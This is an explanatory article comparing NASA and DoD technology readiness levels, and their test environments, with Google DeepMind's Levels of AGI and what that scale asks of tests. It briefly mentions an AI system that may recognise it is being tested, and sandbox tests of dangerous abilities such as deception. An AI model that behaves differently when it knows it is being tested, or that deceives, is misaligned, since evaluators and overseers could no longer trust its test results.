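# Test environments in technology readiness levels and in AGI levels

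## Technology readiness levels and AGI levels in outline

Technology readiness levels (TRLs) rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9. NASA devised them in the 1970s as a common measure for very different space technologies, and the US Department of Defense (DoD) later adopted them for its own purchases. A technology moves up the scale largely by working in settings increasingly close to its eventual use. A new sensor might be tested first on a laboratory bench, then in a chamber that imitates the cold and vacuum of orbit, and finally on a spacecraft.

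Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, though definitions differ on which tasks and which humans. Researchers have proposed scales of progress toward it, and an AGI level is a step on such a scale. The AI company Google DeepMind has a scale called Levels of AGI, which is numbered like technology readiness levels (TRLs). Its levels depend on how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks, whereas a TRL depends on where a technology has worked.

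### What a readiness level is for

Designers of a satellite or a fighter aircraft have to decide which new technologies to build into it. If one of them doesn't work, it holds up the rest of the project. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for the US Congress. Its *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) links technologies less mature than recommended to delays and cost increases. The purpose of a readiness assessment is to judge whether a technology is mature enough to go into a larger system without too much risk.

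Under the procedure in DoD's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guidebook* (2023), a programme first lists its critical technology elements, meaning the new or risky technologies without which the system cannot meet its requirements. Evaluators then examine the evidence for each element and assign it a TRL. So the grade belongs to a part, a guidance algorithm or a propulsion unit, say, and not to the aircraft as a whole. In plain words, DoD's nine levels for hardware are these:

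1. Researchers have observed and reported the basic principles.
2. Someone has worked out a possible application, which is still speculative.
3. Analysis and laboratory experiments show that the critical function works.
4. The basic components work together in a laboratory, in a rough assembly that engineers call a breadboard.
5. The components work together in a relevant environment, with reasonably realistic equipment around them.
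6. A representative model or prototype works in a relevant environment.
7. A prototype at or near the planned system works in an operational environment.
8. The actual system, in its final form, has passed its tests under the expected conditions.
9. The actual system has worked in real missions.

The list includes three kinds of setting. Tests in a laboratory environment show whether the principle works, without reproducing the conditions of use. A relevant environment reproduces the most important and most stressing of those conditions. An operational environment, which for NASA is space, is where people will use the finished system.

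*Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015), a study based on interviews at seven organisations from NASA to BP, describes each level as a demonstration requirement that covers both the environment and how completely the technology is assembled. Levels 5 and 6 both require a "relevant" environment, but engineers test components at level 5 and a prototype of the system or subsystem at level 6. Level 7 is more demanding in both respects, with a prototype closer to the planned system and a real setting instead of a simulated one.

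Olechowski and colleagues describe a DoD process in which a technology should reach TRL 4 by the first major review of a programme, TRL 6 by the second and TRL 7 by the third. The second review, Milestone B, opens full system development, and its requirement is set by law. A major defense programme cannot pass Milestone B until the responsible official certifies that its technology has worked in a relevant environment.

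Olechowski and colleagues cite two studies on whether technology readiness is linked to programme performance. In the first, which covered 62 DoD programmes, those whose technologies had reached TRL 7 by the start of system development finished practically on time and on budget. In programmes with less mature technologies, development costs grew by 32% on average and schedules slipped by 20 months. This is a correlation, and the programmes with mature technologies may have been easier. The second study found no significant relationship between holding a formal readiness assessment and better programme performance. The two results are compatible if the maturity of the technology affects performance and an assessment alone does little to change that maturity, but neither study shows whether this is so.

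### Where the readiness scale came from

NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified* credits NASA researcher Stan Sadin with the first version of the scale, in 1974. It had seven levels, which NASA did not formally define until 1989, when the scale first appeared in an outside publication. That publication attributed the scale to a disagreement within NASA. According to Olechowski and colleagues, researchers and mission planners had different ideas of what proved that a technology was ready. The scale gave them a shared standard of evidence, and later users still value it mainly as a common language between the people who invent a technology and those who must rely on it.

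The nine-level version dates from *Technology Readiness Levels* (Mankins, 1995), a white paper by a NASA manager that described each level in detail, with an example and a rough indication of cost. The earlier scale had stopped at a system validated in space. The new one added levels for an actual system that had passed its flight qualification (TRL 8) and one that had succeeded in real missions (TRL 9).

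Mankins wrote that NASA had used technology readiness levels "on-and-off" for years and had not always carried out the TRL 7 step, a prototype demonstration in space. He expected that step only where a technology was critical to a mission and relatively risky, since the demonstration costs a significant fraction of the price of the actual system. He also wrote that demonstrations at TRL 6 and 7 are done more to give management confidence than to advance the research.

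In 1999 DoD's auditor, the GAO (then the General Accounting Office), reported that immature technology was raising the risk of weapons programmes, and recommended wider use of TRLs. DoD followed this recommendation and formally endorsed them in 2001. The scale has since spread to oil and gas, power systems and consumer electronics. Funding bodies have adopted it too. The European Commission's Horizon 2020 research programme, for example, made TRLs a basis for eligibility. Many adopters have reworded particular levels, but their scales stay close to NASA's.

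### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) introduced Levels of AGI in *Position*, a paper they have since revised. They modelled the levels on the standard levels of driving automation, which had given engineers and regulators a common way to talk about self-driving cars. The paper aims to do the same for AGI, so that people can discuss the path toward it as well as the endpoint.

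The scale has two dimensions. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard of performance, and it has two values. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, such as playing chess. A general system handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones such as learning a new skill. Performance is the other dimension. It compares the system with people, and it has six levels:

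| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
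| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

The placements in the right-hand column are approximate and date from September 2023, so they are no guide to current chatbots. Level 4 was called "Virtuoso" in the original version, and the name still appears in older discussions of the scale.

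"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill being tested, so an evaluator would compare a system's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models of 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming, but only Emerging at mathematics and factual accuracy. Because the models were Emerging at most tasks, they counted as Emerging AGI overall.

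A later framework from the same company adds some detail on measurement. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, and proposes plotting a system's score on each against the scores of a human sample. Unlike the sample behind the 2023 percentiles, this one would represent all adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they are skilled at the task. The difference could be large on a programming test, because the median programmer writes far better code than the median adult in this sample. A 50th-percentile score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which population was sampled.

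### Conditions, thresholds and the thing tested

The example of a waterproof jacket helps define a few terms for comparing the two scales. Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell the jacket to mountain rescue teams, who require it to keep the wearer dry for four hours.

The four hours are a performance threshold, which specifies how well the jacket must perform. A demonstration condition is a stated requirement about where and under what circumstances a system must have worked before it earns a level. The team could accept a test under a garden sprinkler, or it could require one on a hillside in a storm, with the jacket worn by somebody who is climbing and sweating. The threshold can be strict while the condition is lax, or the reverse. A jacket that stays dry for ten hours under the sprinkler easily exceeds the threshold but may still leak on the hill, where wind drives rain into the zip.

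The test article is the exact thing tested. If the laboratory soaked a square of fabric, the result applies to the fabric but not the seams. An article that changes must also be graded again. The space shuttle's fuel cells, which made electricity from hydrogen and oxygen, were at TRL 9. NASA would grade a proposal for a major improvement to them at TRL 1, while the original design stayed at TRL 9. Mankins applied a slightly looser rule, under which an upgrade starts over at whatever level suits it.

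The test article is harder to define for AI. It consists of the model version together with its tools, instructions, software and computing budget. The software includes the harness, which gives the model its tasks and tools and manages its memory during a test. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system because that is what people will use, but they concede that the intelligence evaluators credit to a model then depends partly on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

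Deployment means putting a system into regular use. It is easy to confuse with a demonstration in an operational environment, since both happen in the real world. The team demonstrates the jacket when one volunteer wears it on one stormy night while colleagues carry spares, and deploys it when it issues the jacket to every member. On the readiness scale, a prototype can reach TRL 7 in a single trial under real conditions, whereas TRL 9 requires successful missions with the finished system. Levels of AGI leaves deployment out on principle.

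The readiness scale also involves performance thresholds, since a failed demonstration does not raise a technology's TRL. But the designers of the larger system set those thresholds by deciding what the part must do, and the TRL records the conditions under which it has done it. A TRL therefore does not measure excellence, and DoD cautions that it does not even measure whether a design is valid. Levels of AGI instead builds its thresholds into the scale, at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles, and none of its six performance levels specifies a setting in which a system has to reach them.

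Whether that absence is a defect depends on several questions:

- What exactly must a test setting contain before it counts as relevant or operational, and who decides?
- Does DeepMind's scale, or any other scale or definition of AGI, require something comparable under another name?
- How much do the results of AI systems change when the tasks or the setting become more realistic?
- Should an AGI level depend on the environment of the test at all, given that a general system has no single intended use?
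- If it should, what could the requirements say, for a test article that changes with every software update and may be able to recognise that it is being tested?

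## What counts as a laboratory, relevant or operational environment

NASA and DoD use the same names for test environments but define them differently. *Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023) gives NASA's definitions, which include an extra environment for the tests that flight hardware must pass before launch. DoD doesn't define a laboratory environment separately, so the table gives DoD's description of TRL 4, the level at which components first work together in a laboratory.

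| Environment | NASA | DoD |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Tests show that the underlying principles work, whatever conditions the finished product will face | Basic components, roughly assembled, work together in a laboratory |
| Relevant | A subset of the operational environment that stresses the new technology where its performance is at risk | A simulation of both the most important and the most stressing aspects of the operational environment |
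| Flight qualification | Ground facilities simulate conditions set by the project, with a margin | No equivalent |
| Operational | The place where the final product will operate: space, or another planet | Conditions that represent the full range of uses, possibly at a test range |

NASA's definition of a laboratory environment includes field tests, as long as their purpose is to find out whether the principle works, not how the technology performs under the conditions of use.

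For NASA, a relevant environment contains only the conditions that threaten the technology being tested. Beauchamp and Frerking give the example of a proposed space telescope whose six-metre mirror would unfold from several petals and work at 30 kelvin, or about −243 °C. A petal's performance in such cold depends on its material, so engineers made one-metre mirrors from different materials, tested them at 30 kelvin and extrapolated the results to the full-sized mirror. This is a TRL 5 test in which the relevant environment is the cold. The example includes no launch vibration or radiation, presumably because neither affected the choice of material.

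DoD defines a relevant environment more broadly, requiring stressing conditions that represent the full range of intended uses. Engineers apply these conditions to find out whether the design needs to change. In an operational environment, they look for unknown design problems.

The two organisations differ most over the operational environment. NASA treats it as a place, so equipment for Mars has to go to Mars to be tested in it. DoD accepts a test range, where an aircraft or vehicle carries the technology under operational conditions, because combat can't be arranged for a test. ECSS (2017), the European body for space standards, describes TRL 7 as a model that demonstrates performance "for the operational environment", where DoD's definition uses "in". Read literally, the European wording allows a ground test if it shows that the equipment would perform in space.

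### Which levels name an environment

People often summarise the readiness scale as a list of increasingly realistic test environments. GAO similarly describes TRLs as ordered by the characteristics of the test environment, but adds that each level also requires greater fidelity in the technology's form and in its integration with other parts. MITRE's *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026), a set of slides about moving new technology into military use, reduces the scale to a single question: "Proven under mission conditions?" Under DoD's definitions, the answer is yes only at TRL 9.

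Only TRL 4 to 7 name a test environment. It is a laboratory at TRL 4, a relevant environment at TRL 5 and 6, and an operational environment at TRL 7. DoD's software scale is a partial exception, because its definition of TRL 8 also mentions an operational environment. At TRL 1 to 3, DoD looks for published research, then analytic studies, then laboratory measurements of separate elements, which engineers compare with their predictions. A proof of concept at TRL 3 usually happens in a laboratory, but the requirement is that the critical function works. The setting still matters at TRL 8 and 9, where tests cover the expected range of conditions and then real missions, but these levels mainly add the finished system and its record in use.

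On NASA's scale, a higher level can involve a less realistic test environment. In the development cycle that Beauchamp and Frerking describe, a prototype reaches TRL 7 in the operational environment, and the finished system then reaches TRL 8 in the flight qualification environment, which engineers simulate on the ground. The level rises because the finished system has replaced the prototype.

The environment is also only one of the things that NASA's assessors grade. For TRL 6 they check all of the following against the requirements of a specific mission:

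- **Function.** The technology delivers the performance that the mission requires.
- **Fidelity of build.** The test article is a prototype that resolves every critical question of scale.
- **Integration.** Engineers have tested a whole subsystem or system.
- **Analysis.** A mathematical model predicts the main measures of performance, and what will limit the technology's life, under operational conditions. The test results agree with it.
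- **Environment.** The tests took place in relevant environments and showed that the technology withstands whatever is likely to wear it out.

Test hardware has its own levels of fidelity, rising from breadboard to brassboard to prototype. A breadboard only has to show that the design can work, so it may lie flat on a laboratory table. A brassboard has roughly the right shape and is built to withstand the relevant conditions. A prototype represents the final design, and engineers test it against its performance and environmental requirements.

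Beauchamp and Frerking cap a component tested in isolation at TRL 5, however realistic the test environment. One of their examples of that level is a 3D printer on the International Space Station, where engineers compared plastic specimens printed in orbit with copies printed on the ground. The specimens were made in space, but the tests concerned the properties of parts and materials. A whole system can reach TRL 6 through a test of the system, or if all its new components have reached TRL 5 and analysis shows that the connections between them are routine and that no new behaviour emerges when they work together.

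NASA's *Technology Assessment/Insertion*, an appendix to its systems engineering handbook, gives a system the TRL of its least mature element. Even when every part has a high TRL, the system gets a lower one until engineers have integrated the parts. How much lower depends on how hard they judge the integration to be.

### Terrain relative navigation, from concept to Mars

Beauchamp and Frerking trace terrain relative navigation, which helps a spacecraft land at a chosen spot, through all nine levels. The lander photographs the ground during its descent and works out where it is by matching the photographs with pictures taken earlier from orbit.

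The idea reached TRL 1 in 1989, when a study for a Mars mission explored ways to land precisely. It reached TRL 2 in 2004, when a proposal described the technique's benefits and the performance it would need on many bodies in the solar system. In 2005, analysis and experiments provided the proof of concept for TRL 3 by showing that a computer could match features in descent images to orbital images of Mars. None of this work involved a test environment as the scale uses the term.

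For TRL 4, in 2007, engineers tested navigation software on data from a sounding rocket, which climbs to the edge of space and falls back without entering orbit. They flew the rocket to imitate the conditions of a Mars landing and recorded images, motion-sensor readings and the rocket's true position. The software processed these recordings afterwards, and its answers could be checked against the true position. Data from a real descent could support a level whose name includes the word "laboratory" because the software itself had not flown, did not have to keep up with a falling vehicle, and could not send anything off course if it made a mistake.

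By 2013 engineers had built a version that worked in real time. It ran on prototype computing hardware that they could develop into a flight computer, and its camera and motion sensor met the requirements for Mars. In laboratory tests, it processed images fast enough, and its results at short range scaled well to the performance predicted at the distances of a Mars landing. The system reached TRL 5. The physical conditions were less demanding than on the rocket flight, but the laboratory tests added the time limit and hardware of real use, which the flight had left out.

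In 2015 the completed prototype flew on a crewed helicopter over a wide variety of scenes, again in real time. The system now had to handle live images, the aircraft's motion and terrain that differed from one flight to the next. Engineers also ran extensive simulations of the planned Mars landing, which no helicopter could reproduce. The flights and simulations together brought the technology to TRL 6.

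The TRL 7 demonstration followed in the same year. Engineers installed the prototype on a rocket that takes off and lands vertically, and the rocket made two precise landings in a closed loop. In a closed loop, the system's estimate of its position steers the vehicle, so an error changes the flight path and therefore the next image the camera takes. Small errors may build on one another, so a system that does well on recorded or passively observed data can still fail in a closed loop.

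These landings took place on Earth, but NASA defines the operational environment for space equipment as space or another planet. The grade therefore depends on a judgement that a rocket-powered descent on Earth matches one on Mars in the ways that matter to this technology. That seems reasonable for a system that mainly has to recognise ground features during a fast descent, though a stricter assessor could have kept it at TRL 6.

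The system reached TRL 8 in 2020. Engineers had delivered the final hardware to the spacecraft in 2018, after environmental tests, and finished the software in 2019. They then flew the system on a helicopter again, found that the results matched their simulations, and completed the tests of the whole flight system in April 2020. A helicopter flight had contributed to TRL 6 five years earlier, but the same kind of setting now contributed to a higher level because engineers had finished the version designed for the Mars mission.

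The mission landed its rover on Mars in 2021 and used terrain relative navigation during the final descent, which raised the technology to TRL 9. No earlier test could combine Mars's actual terrain, atmosphere and gravity at the end of a long journey through space.

### Ready for which use?

A TRL depends on a particular set of requirements, which become more specific as the level rises. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, assessors can grade an early technology against a general class of missions. At middle levels they use a reference mission, a worked-out example of what the technology might do. From TRL 6 upwards they use the requirements of one specific mission.

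NASA's assessments used to be inconsistent partly because people left those requirements unstated. Beauchamp and Frerking give the example of a new technology that has qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars. An instrument may have worked for years in a vacuum without ever being exposed to Martian dust. If somebody calls it "TRL 9" without naming the use, a team planning a Mars mission may take on a risk without knowing it.

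Projects often reuse equipment from earlier ones. Under NASA's guidance for such "heritage" systems, a change of architecture and environment lowers the TRL to 5, at least initially. If analysis then shows that the new architecture or environment is close enough to the old one, the TRL can return to 6 or 7, but the system still loses the TRL 9 it earned in its earlier use. Unlike the space shuttle's improved fuel cells, which had to start again because the test article had changed, a heritage system may be identical to the original and still drop in TRL because it will operate in a new environment.

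NASA presents the drop to TRL 5 as a starting point for assessors and does not derive it from a calculation. It is a sensible default because the equipment evidently works, so it does not need to return to proof of concept, but nobody has yet shown that it works under the new stresses.

The user can also be part of the environment, as DoD illustrates with a helmet-mounted display. The display projects images onto the retina and would let infantry soldiers use a computer while walking long distances, in bad weather and possibly under fire. Commanders of Stryker armoured vehicles have viewed their onboard computers through such a display, and helicopter pilots have their own prototype. DoD counts these tests as TRL 6. For TRL 7, the military would have to test the display in the infantry soldier's operational environment.

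A Stryker and a helicopter are real military settings with real users, but for the infantry they only approximate an operational environment. A vehicle commander sits down, has the vehicle's power supply and doesn't carry the equipment over a hill. Field use by one group therefore gives another group the kind of evidence that comes from a test in a relevant environment.

### Environments for software

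Vacuum and vibration mean little to a computer program, so the readiness scale needs another account of the environment for software. DoD suggests five kinds of environment that assessors should consider for any technology, most of which apply to software:

- The physical environment includes processors, servers and networks as well as heat, weather and jamming.
- The logical environment consists of the other programs with which the software exchanges information, and the operating systems and protocols involved.
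- The data environment covers the format of the data, how fast it arrives and how much of it gets lost on the way.
- The security environment includes firewalls, likely attackers and their methods.
- The user environment covers the number of users, their training and how they use the system.

DoD also has a separate version of the nine levels for software. Between TRL 3 and TRL 7 both the problems and the surroundings become more realistic:

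| Level | Problems and data | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| TRL 3 | Partially representative data | Separate components in an environment with limited functions |
| TRL 4 | A synthetic problem of full size, or fully representative data | A stand-alone prototype in a development environment |
| TRL 5 | Realistic problems | Simulated connections to existing systems, on processors like those expected in use |
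| TRL 6 | Realistic problems of full size | Partial integration with existing hardware and software |
| TRL 7 | The critical functions, measured against requirements | Close integration with operational systems, under operational conditions |

A claim to TRL 6 requires evidence of performance on full-scale, realistic problems. For example, a program that plans supply routes has to handle a network as large and untidy as the real one, not just ten invented depots, although the test may take place in a laboratory. Its developers also need to understand how the laboratory differs from the operational environment, and should have begun to analyse how people will interact with the program.

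TRL 7 adds the conditions of real use. DoD names system loading, user interaction, security and realistic communications, which include limited bandwidth, delays and jitter (unpredictable variation in delay). The route planner might have produced excellent plans for one expert on a lightly loaded machine. The planning problem may be no harder now, but hundreds of people send requests at the same time over a poor satellite link, some of them make typing mistakes, and an adversary tries to get in.

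DoD's relevant and operational environments for software include networks that are congested or under attack, so the security requirement goes beyond a check for known weaknesses. DoD's questions for assessors include whether the software can work when neighbouring systems are partly out of action, how users would know that an attack was under way, and whether the environment will change over the technology's lifetime. For autonomous systems, DoD also asks whether users would have to place unprecedented trust in the technology for it to be effective, which would be hard to judge from a test without the intended users.

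NASA has been less sure that the scale suits software. The National Research Council's *Definitions of Technology Readiness Levels* (2008) reproduces a NASA scale with a software column, in which TRL 9 requires thoroughly debugged software, complete documentation and successful operation in the operational environment. *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a page from NASA's Earth science technology office, notes that information systems need more precise categories than the basic definitions provide. NASA left software out of its 2020 guide to best practice because, according to Beauchamp and Frerking, software TRLs were not standard in the software community.

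The omission is awkward because the guide's own example of a full life cycle, terrain relative navigation, depends heavily on algorithms. But that software did one task on one spacecraft, and engineers could grade it as part of a physical system that had to land. The omission shows that NASA's specialists doubted the software levels, but conditions such as load and security may still be the right ones to test.

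### How to demonstrate that a technology works in a relevant environment

DoD calls environment "perhaps the most difficult characteristic to interpret" in the scale. Part of the difficulty is the phrase "full spectrum". A military radio might have to work in deserts, cities and jungles, in vehicles and on foot, with and without enemy jamming. Testers can't try every combination, but DoD warns that a few demonstrations under favourable conditions are not enough.

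DoD therefore allows a programme either to test the technology across the full range of intended uses, or to test the important uses and extend its confidence to the others through accepted methods of analysis. The same choice applies to demonstrations in an operational environment.

Programmes can afford to meet the standard because they can extend test results by analysis, which works well where engineers have a reliable theory. For example, engineers can use aerodynamics to relate the forces on a model in a wind tunnel to those on an aircraft, so a programme doesn't have to fly at every combination of speed and altitude. Engineers usually assess a new ship's hull through calculations and scale models in a towing tank. But if the design departs greatly from existing ships, DoD says that they usually need a full-scale prototype, because there is too little experience to support the extrapolation.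 The method of analysis has to be an accepted one, so a programme cannot fill gaps in its tests with a model that only it trusts.

Missile sensors show how assessors choose which conditions to reproduce. For a sensor that has to find a target on the ground, DoD considers that a test from a tower may be adequate for TRL 5 if the tower gives the correct viewpoint and distance and motion doesn't affect the sensor's performance. If motion does affect it, an aircraft may have to carry the sensor. Motion almost always matters to missile guidance, so TRL 5 tests normally use an aircraft. For TRL 6, the sensor normally flies on a prototype missile or a substitute for one.

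DoD rates the fuze, which sets off the warhead, at TRL 6 only after a flight test with the mechanism that keeps the warhead safe until the right moment. So the relevant environment can be a tower for one part of a missile and flight for another. The assessor has to know which conditions affect how each part works, and that requires some understanding of how it could fail.

DoD also warns that environmental qualification tests for space hardware, which expose equipment to vacuum, extreme temperatures, solar radiation or the impact of tiny meteorites, are not the same as the demonstration in a relevant environment that TRL 6 requires. These are surely among the most stressing conditions in space, and DoD does not explain why testing under them is not enough, but its definition of a relevant environment suggests a reason. The demonstration has to show that a representative prototype performs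 the required function under the conditions that put that function at risk, and a part can survive a vacuum chamber without working properly there.

### Who decides, and what depends on the decision

The meaning of "relevant" varies between technologies, so it has to be defined each time. In NASA's process, the developer and the customer agree on the performance, environment and lifetime requirements before the assessment. DoD leaves the definitions of "relevant" and "operational" to an independent review team, which should set them before it assigns any levels. The team also has to present what it knows and doesn't know about the environment, and how the test environment differs from the expected one.

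The order matters because the people involved have an interest in the result. If they defined the environment after the test, they could fit the definition to whatever the programme had already passed. DoD warns that contractors' managers can be too optimistic about a technology before a contract award. Beauchamp and Frerking report that technologists at NASA overestimated readiness, while flight projects were too averse to risk. Review boards also differed from one call for proposals to the next, and NASA's centres differed from one another. Clearer definitions can reduce such disagreements, but NASA accepts that assessors will still have to make judgement calls and recommends a balanced team of experienced people.

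Official bodies also disagree about how much realism a programme needs before it commits large sums. NASA expects new technology to reach TRL 6 by the preliminary design review, and DoD expects the same by Milestone B, so both accept a relevant environment at that point. GAO has argued since the late 1990s that a programme should prove its critical technologies in their intended operational environment, which corresponds to TRL 7, before it commits to product development. Requiring TRL 7 this early would catch more problems while they are still cheap to fix, but it also means paying for a realistic prototype and a field test before anyone has decided to build the product.

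The legal force of the relevant-environment test has recently weakened. DoD's 2023 guidebook still quoted the law that made certification a condition of Milestone B, and noted that the responsible official could waive the requirement. In December 2024 Congress changed the title of the provision, section 4252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, from a certification "required before" Milestone B approval to "factors to be considered before" it. Under the current section, in the U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs*, the official confirms having considered a list of factors, including demonstration in a relevant environment. The new title also appears in a text of the Code that includes laws passed up to 2026.

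Congress still requires the Secretary of Defense to conduct or approve a risk assessment before Milestone B, under another section of the U.S. Code, *Independent technical risk assessments*. The assessment must identify any critical technology not yet successfully demonstrated in a relevant environment. So an official must know that the demonstration is missing, but may approve the programme anyway. DoD has issued a new edition of its guidebook, dated February 2025, which MITRE's slides link to.

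### The scale outside space programmes

The engineers in these examples knew what they were building, but funding bodies that apply TRLs to all kinds of research, as the European Union does, have no such common reference. Héder (2017), quoted in Wikipedia's *Technology readiness level*, found that the "concreteness and sophistication of the TRL scale gradually diminished" as its use spread beyond space programmes.

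The designers of a Mars lander use "relevant environment" to mean a few specific stresses, which they can list and argue about. In a funding programme that covers medicines, batteries and software, the term has no definite meaning until an applicant names a use, and the applicant has a reason to choose an easy one. Two projects can therefore both claim TRL 5 after tests that differ greatly in difficulty, so an evaluator learns very little by comparing the numbers.

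Versions of the scale assign the same environments to different levels. In the National Academies' *Table of Technology Readiness Levels*, which credits GAO as its source, TRL 5 is "laboratory scale validation" and TRL 7 is a full-scale prototype in a relevant environment. DoD requires a relevant environment at TRL 5 and an operational one at TRL 7. A full-scale prototype that has worked only in a relevant environment is therefore at TRL 7 in the National Academies' table but at TRL 6 on DoD's scale. Anyone who quotes a TRL has to give the version of the scale as well as the intended use.

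An adopter can also make the conditions stricter. *TRL Definition*, from the Malaysian oil company Petronas, reserves its top level, "Field Proven", for production units that have operated for more than three years in their intended system, with acceptable reliability and a low risk of early failure. Equipment that has run there for less time stays one level below. NASA's and DoD's definitions of TRL 9 require successful missions but set no minimum period. Petronas could set one because it knew where its equipment would work and what kind of failure it feared. A funding body cannot know this about every technology it supports, nor can an assessor know it about every use of a general AI system.

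## What Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI ask of a test

Suppose a company announced that its latest system was a Competent AGI, which is Level 2 on Google DeepMind's scale. Somebody used to assessing technology readiness would ask the company five questions:

1. What standard did the system have to meet?
2. How much of the range of possible uses did the tests cover?
3. What exactly did the testers test?
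4. Where did they test it?
5. How often has the system worked, over what period, and how often has it failed?

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) answers the first two questions in fair detail and says little about the other three. It explicitly does not propose a benchmark, because building one is so complex and should involve many organisations and disciplines. It aims to clarify what a benchmark should measure, so the paper alone cannot settle the company's claim.

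### The principles behind the levels

Morris and colleagues start from six principles that they think any definition of AGI should meet. Two shaped the scale: a definition should cover both generality and performance, and it should mark stages on the way to AGI instead of a single endpoint. The other four concern measurement. One is that evaluators should look at what a system can do, not how it does it, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a human. Another is that AGI requires cognitive and metacognitive tasks but not physical ones, though physical skills make a system more general.

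Principle 4 is "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Under this principle, demonstrating that a system can perform the required tasks at a given level "should be sufficient for declaring the system to be an AGI", and deployment in the open world "should not be inherent in the definition of AGI". For example, a definition could require that a system has replaced a certain amount of human labour, or only that it is capable of doing so. Morris and colleagues prefer the second, because requiring deployment introduces legal and social hurdles unrelated to the technology, as well as possible ethical and safety concerns.

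The principle calls for a demonstration but does not specify where it should take place. A list of exam questions would satisfy it, and so would a trial in a working office with a person checking every output.

Principle 5, "Focus on Ecological Validity", is to choose tasks that correspond to real ones "that people value", including for social and artistic reasons as well as economic ones. Morris and colleagues accept that this may mean giving up some traditional AI measures that are easy to automate but don't measure the skills people care about.

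As worded, this principle applies to the task but not to its surroundings. Writing a letter of complaint is a task that people value, so a test of it would satisfy the principle whether the tester supplied a tidy summary of the facts or a folder of contradictory receipts.

### The standard and the range of tasks

The performance standard is the clearest part of the scale. From Level 2 upwards, it is a percentile of skilled adults, and it is the same for every use, whereas the performance required for a TRL depends on the intended use. A system that translates as well as the median professional is rated Competent, even though it may be better than a tourist needs and not good enough for a criminal trial.

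Morris and colleagues touch on this problem in a footnote about self-driving cars. They suggest that fully autonomous vehicles might count as Level 4 but may have to reach Level 5 before the public accepts them as safe.

A percentile also depends on the conditions the comparison group worked under. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those people may use tools, including AI tools, and think the answer may vary by task. They would prefer to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with drivers who have modern driver-assistance technology, because the realistic alternative to a self-driving car is a driver with some such technology.

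An AI system's level can depend on whether the people it is compared with use tools. Suppose the median accountant finds 70 of 100 planted errors by hand and 90 with auditing software. An AI system that finds 80 is Competent compared with accountants working by hand, but not compared with accountants using the software.

Under Morris and colleagues' basic rule, a general system must reach its level on "most" cognitive tasks. They regard metacognitive abilities, such as learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help, as prerequisites for generality. They want a benchmark that also covers language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence and creativity. They do not list the tasks or decide whether some should be compulsory at certain levels.

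"Levels of AGI" also leaves open what share of the tasks a system must pass. The definition refers to "most" tasks and a later passage to "the majority" of the benchmark. But a footnote gives the expected share as "a very high percentage", though probably less than 100%, because people's abilities are uneven too and they still count as generally intelligent. A system that matched the median skilled adult on 60% of tasks would be a Competent AGI under the definition but probably not under the footnote.

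No list could include every task that a general system might do, so Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" with an agreed procedure for adding tasks. To show that a system had not reached a level, testers would only need to find several tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If the system passed most of the benchmark, including tasks that the testers had added, they would assume that it had the corresponding generality. It might still fail at an untried task, but Morris and colleagues expect such failures to be too unusual to matter in practice.

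The added tasks could serve some of the same purpose as the stressing conditions in a readiness test, because testers can aim them at suspected weaknesses. DoD requires an accepted method of analysis for extending results to untested uses, whereas Morris and colleagues rely on the breadth of the tasks. Breadth is a reasonable basis for extending results to other tasks if the tested ones are a fair sample of what people will want done. It is less convincing for other settings, because a thousand varied tasks can all come with a clear written request, complete information and no interruptions.

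The scale cannot express partial coverage either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticized the scale for treating generality as either "narrow" or "general". They proposed five levels of generality for AI agents, based on the range of tasks an agent has mastered. A system that could handle all of a hospital's paperwork but no advanced mathematics would be hard to place on a scale with two values, whereas a readiness assessor could name the use for which it was ready.

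### The system, the setting and the record

The scale's table of examples mixes finished products, such as ChatGPT and Siri, with Llama 2, a model that developers can build into many products. It does not specify the tools, instructions or computing budget for any of them. It could hardly do so, because its placements are not test results. Morris and colleagues describe them as approximations based on published descriptions or on experience with deployed systems. Some of the evidence is therefore informal experience from real use, but a reader cannot tell which placements depend on it.

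Morris and colleagues don't specify a test environment for any level. The only test setting they name is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, which they want for tests of dangerous abilities such as deception or advanced biochemistry. They lean toward including these abilities in a benchmark because most also have beneficial uses.

The sandbox protects the outside world from the test, whereas a relevant environment, in NASA's sense, exposes the technology to whatever threatens its performance. Testers could do both by filling a sandbox with realistic files, networks and simulated users, but Morris and colleagues ask only for suitable isolation.

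Morris and colleagues come closer to specifying a test environment when they discuss open-ended and interactive tasks. In an interactive task, the system's actions affect what it has to deal with next, as they did in the closed-loop landings that brought terrain relative navigation to TRL 7. Morris and colleagues suspect that such tasks have better ecological validity than traditional AI measures, although they are harder to score. They envision including these tasks in a future benchmark but do not require them for any level.

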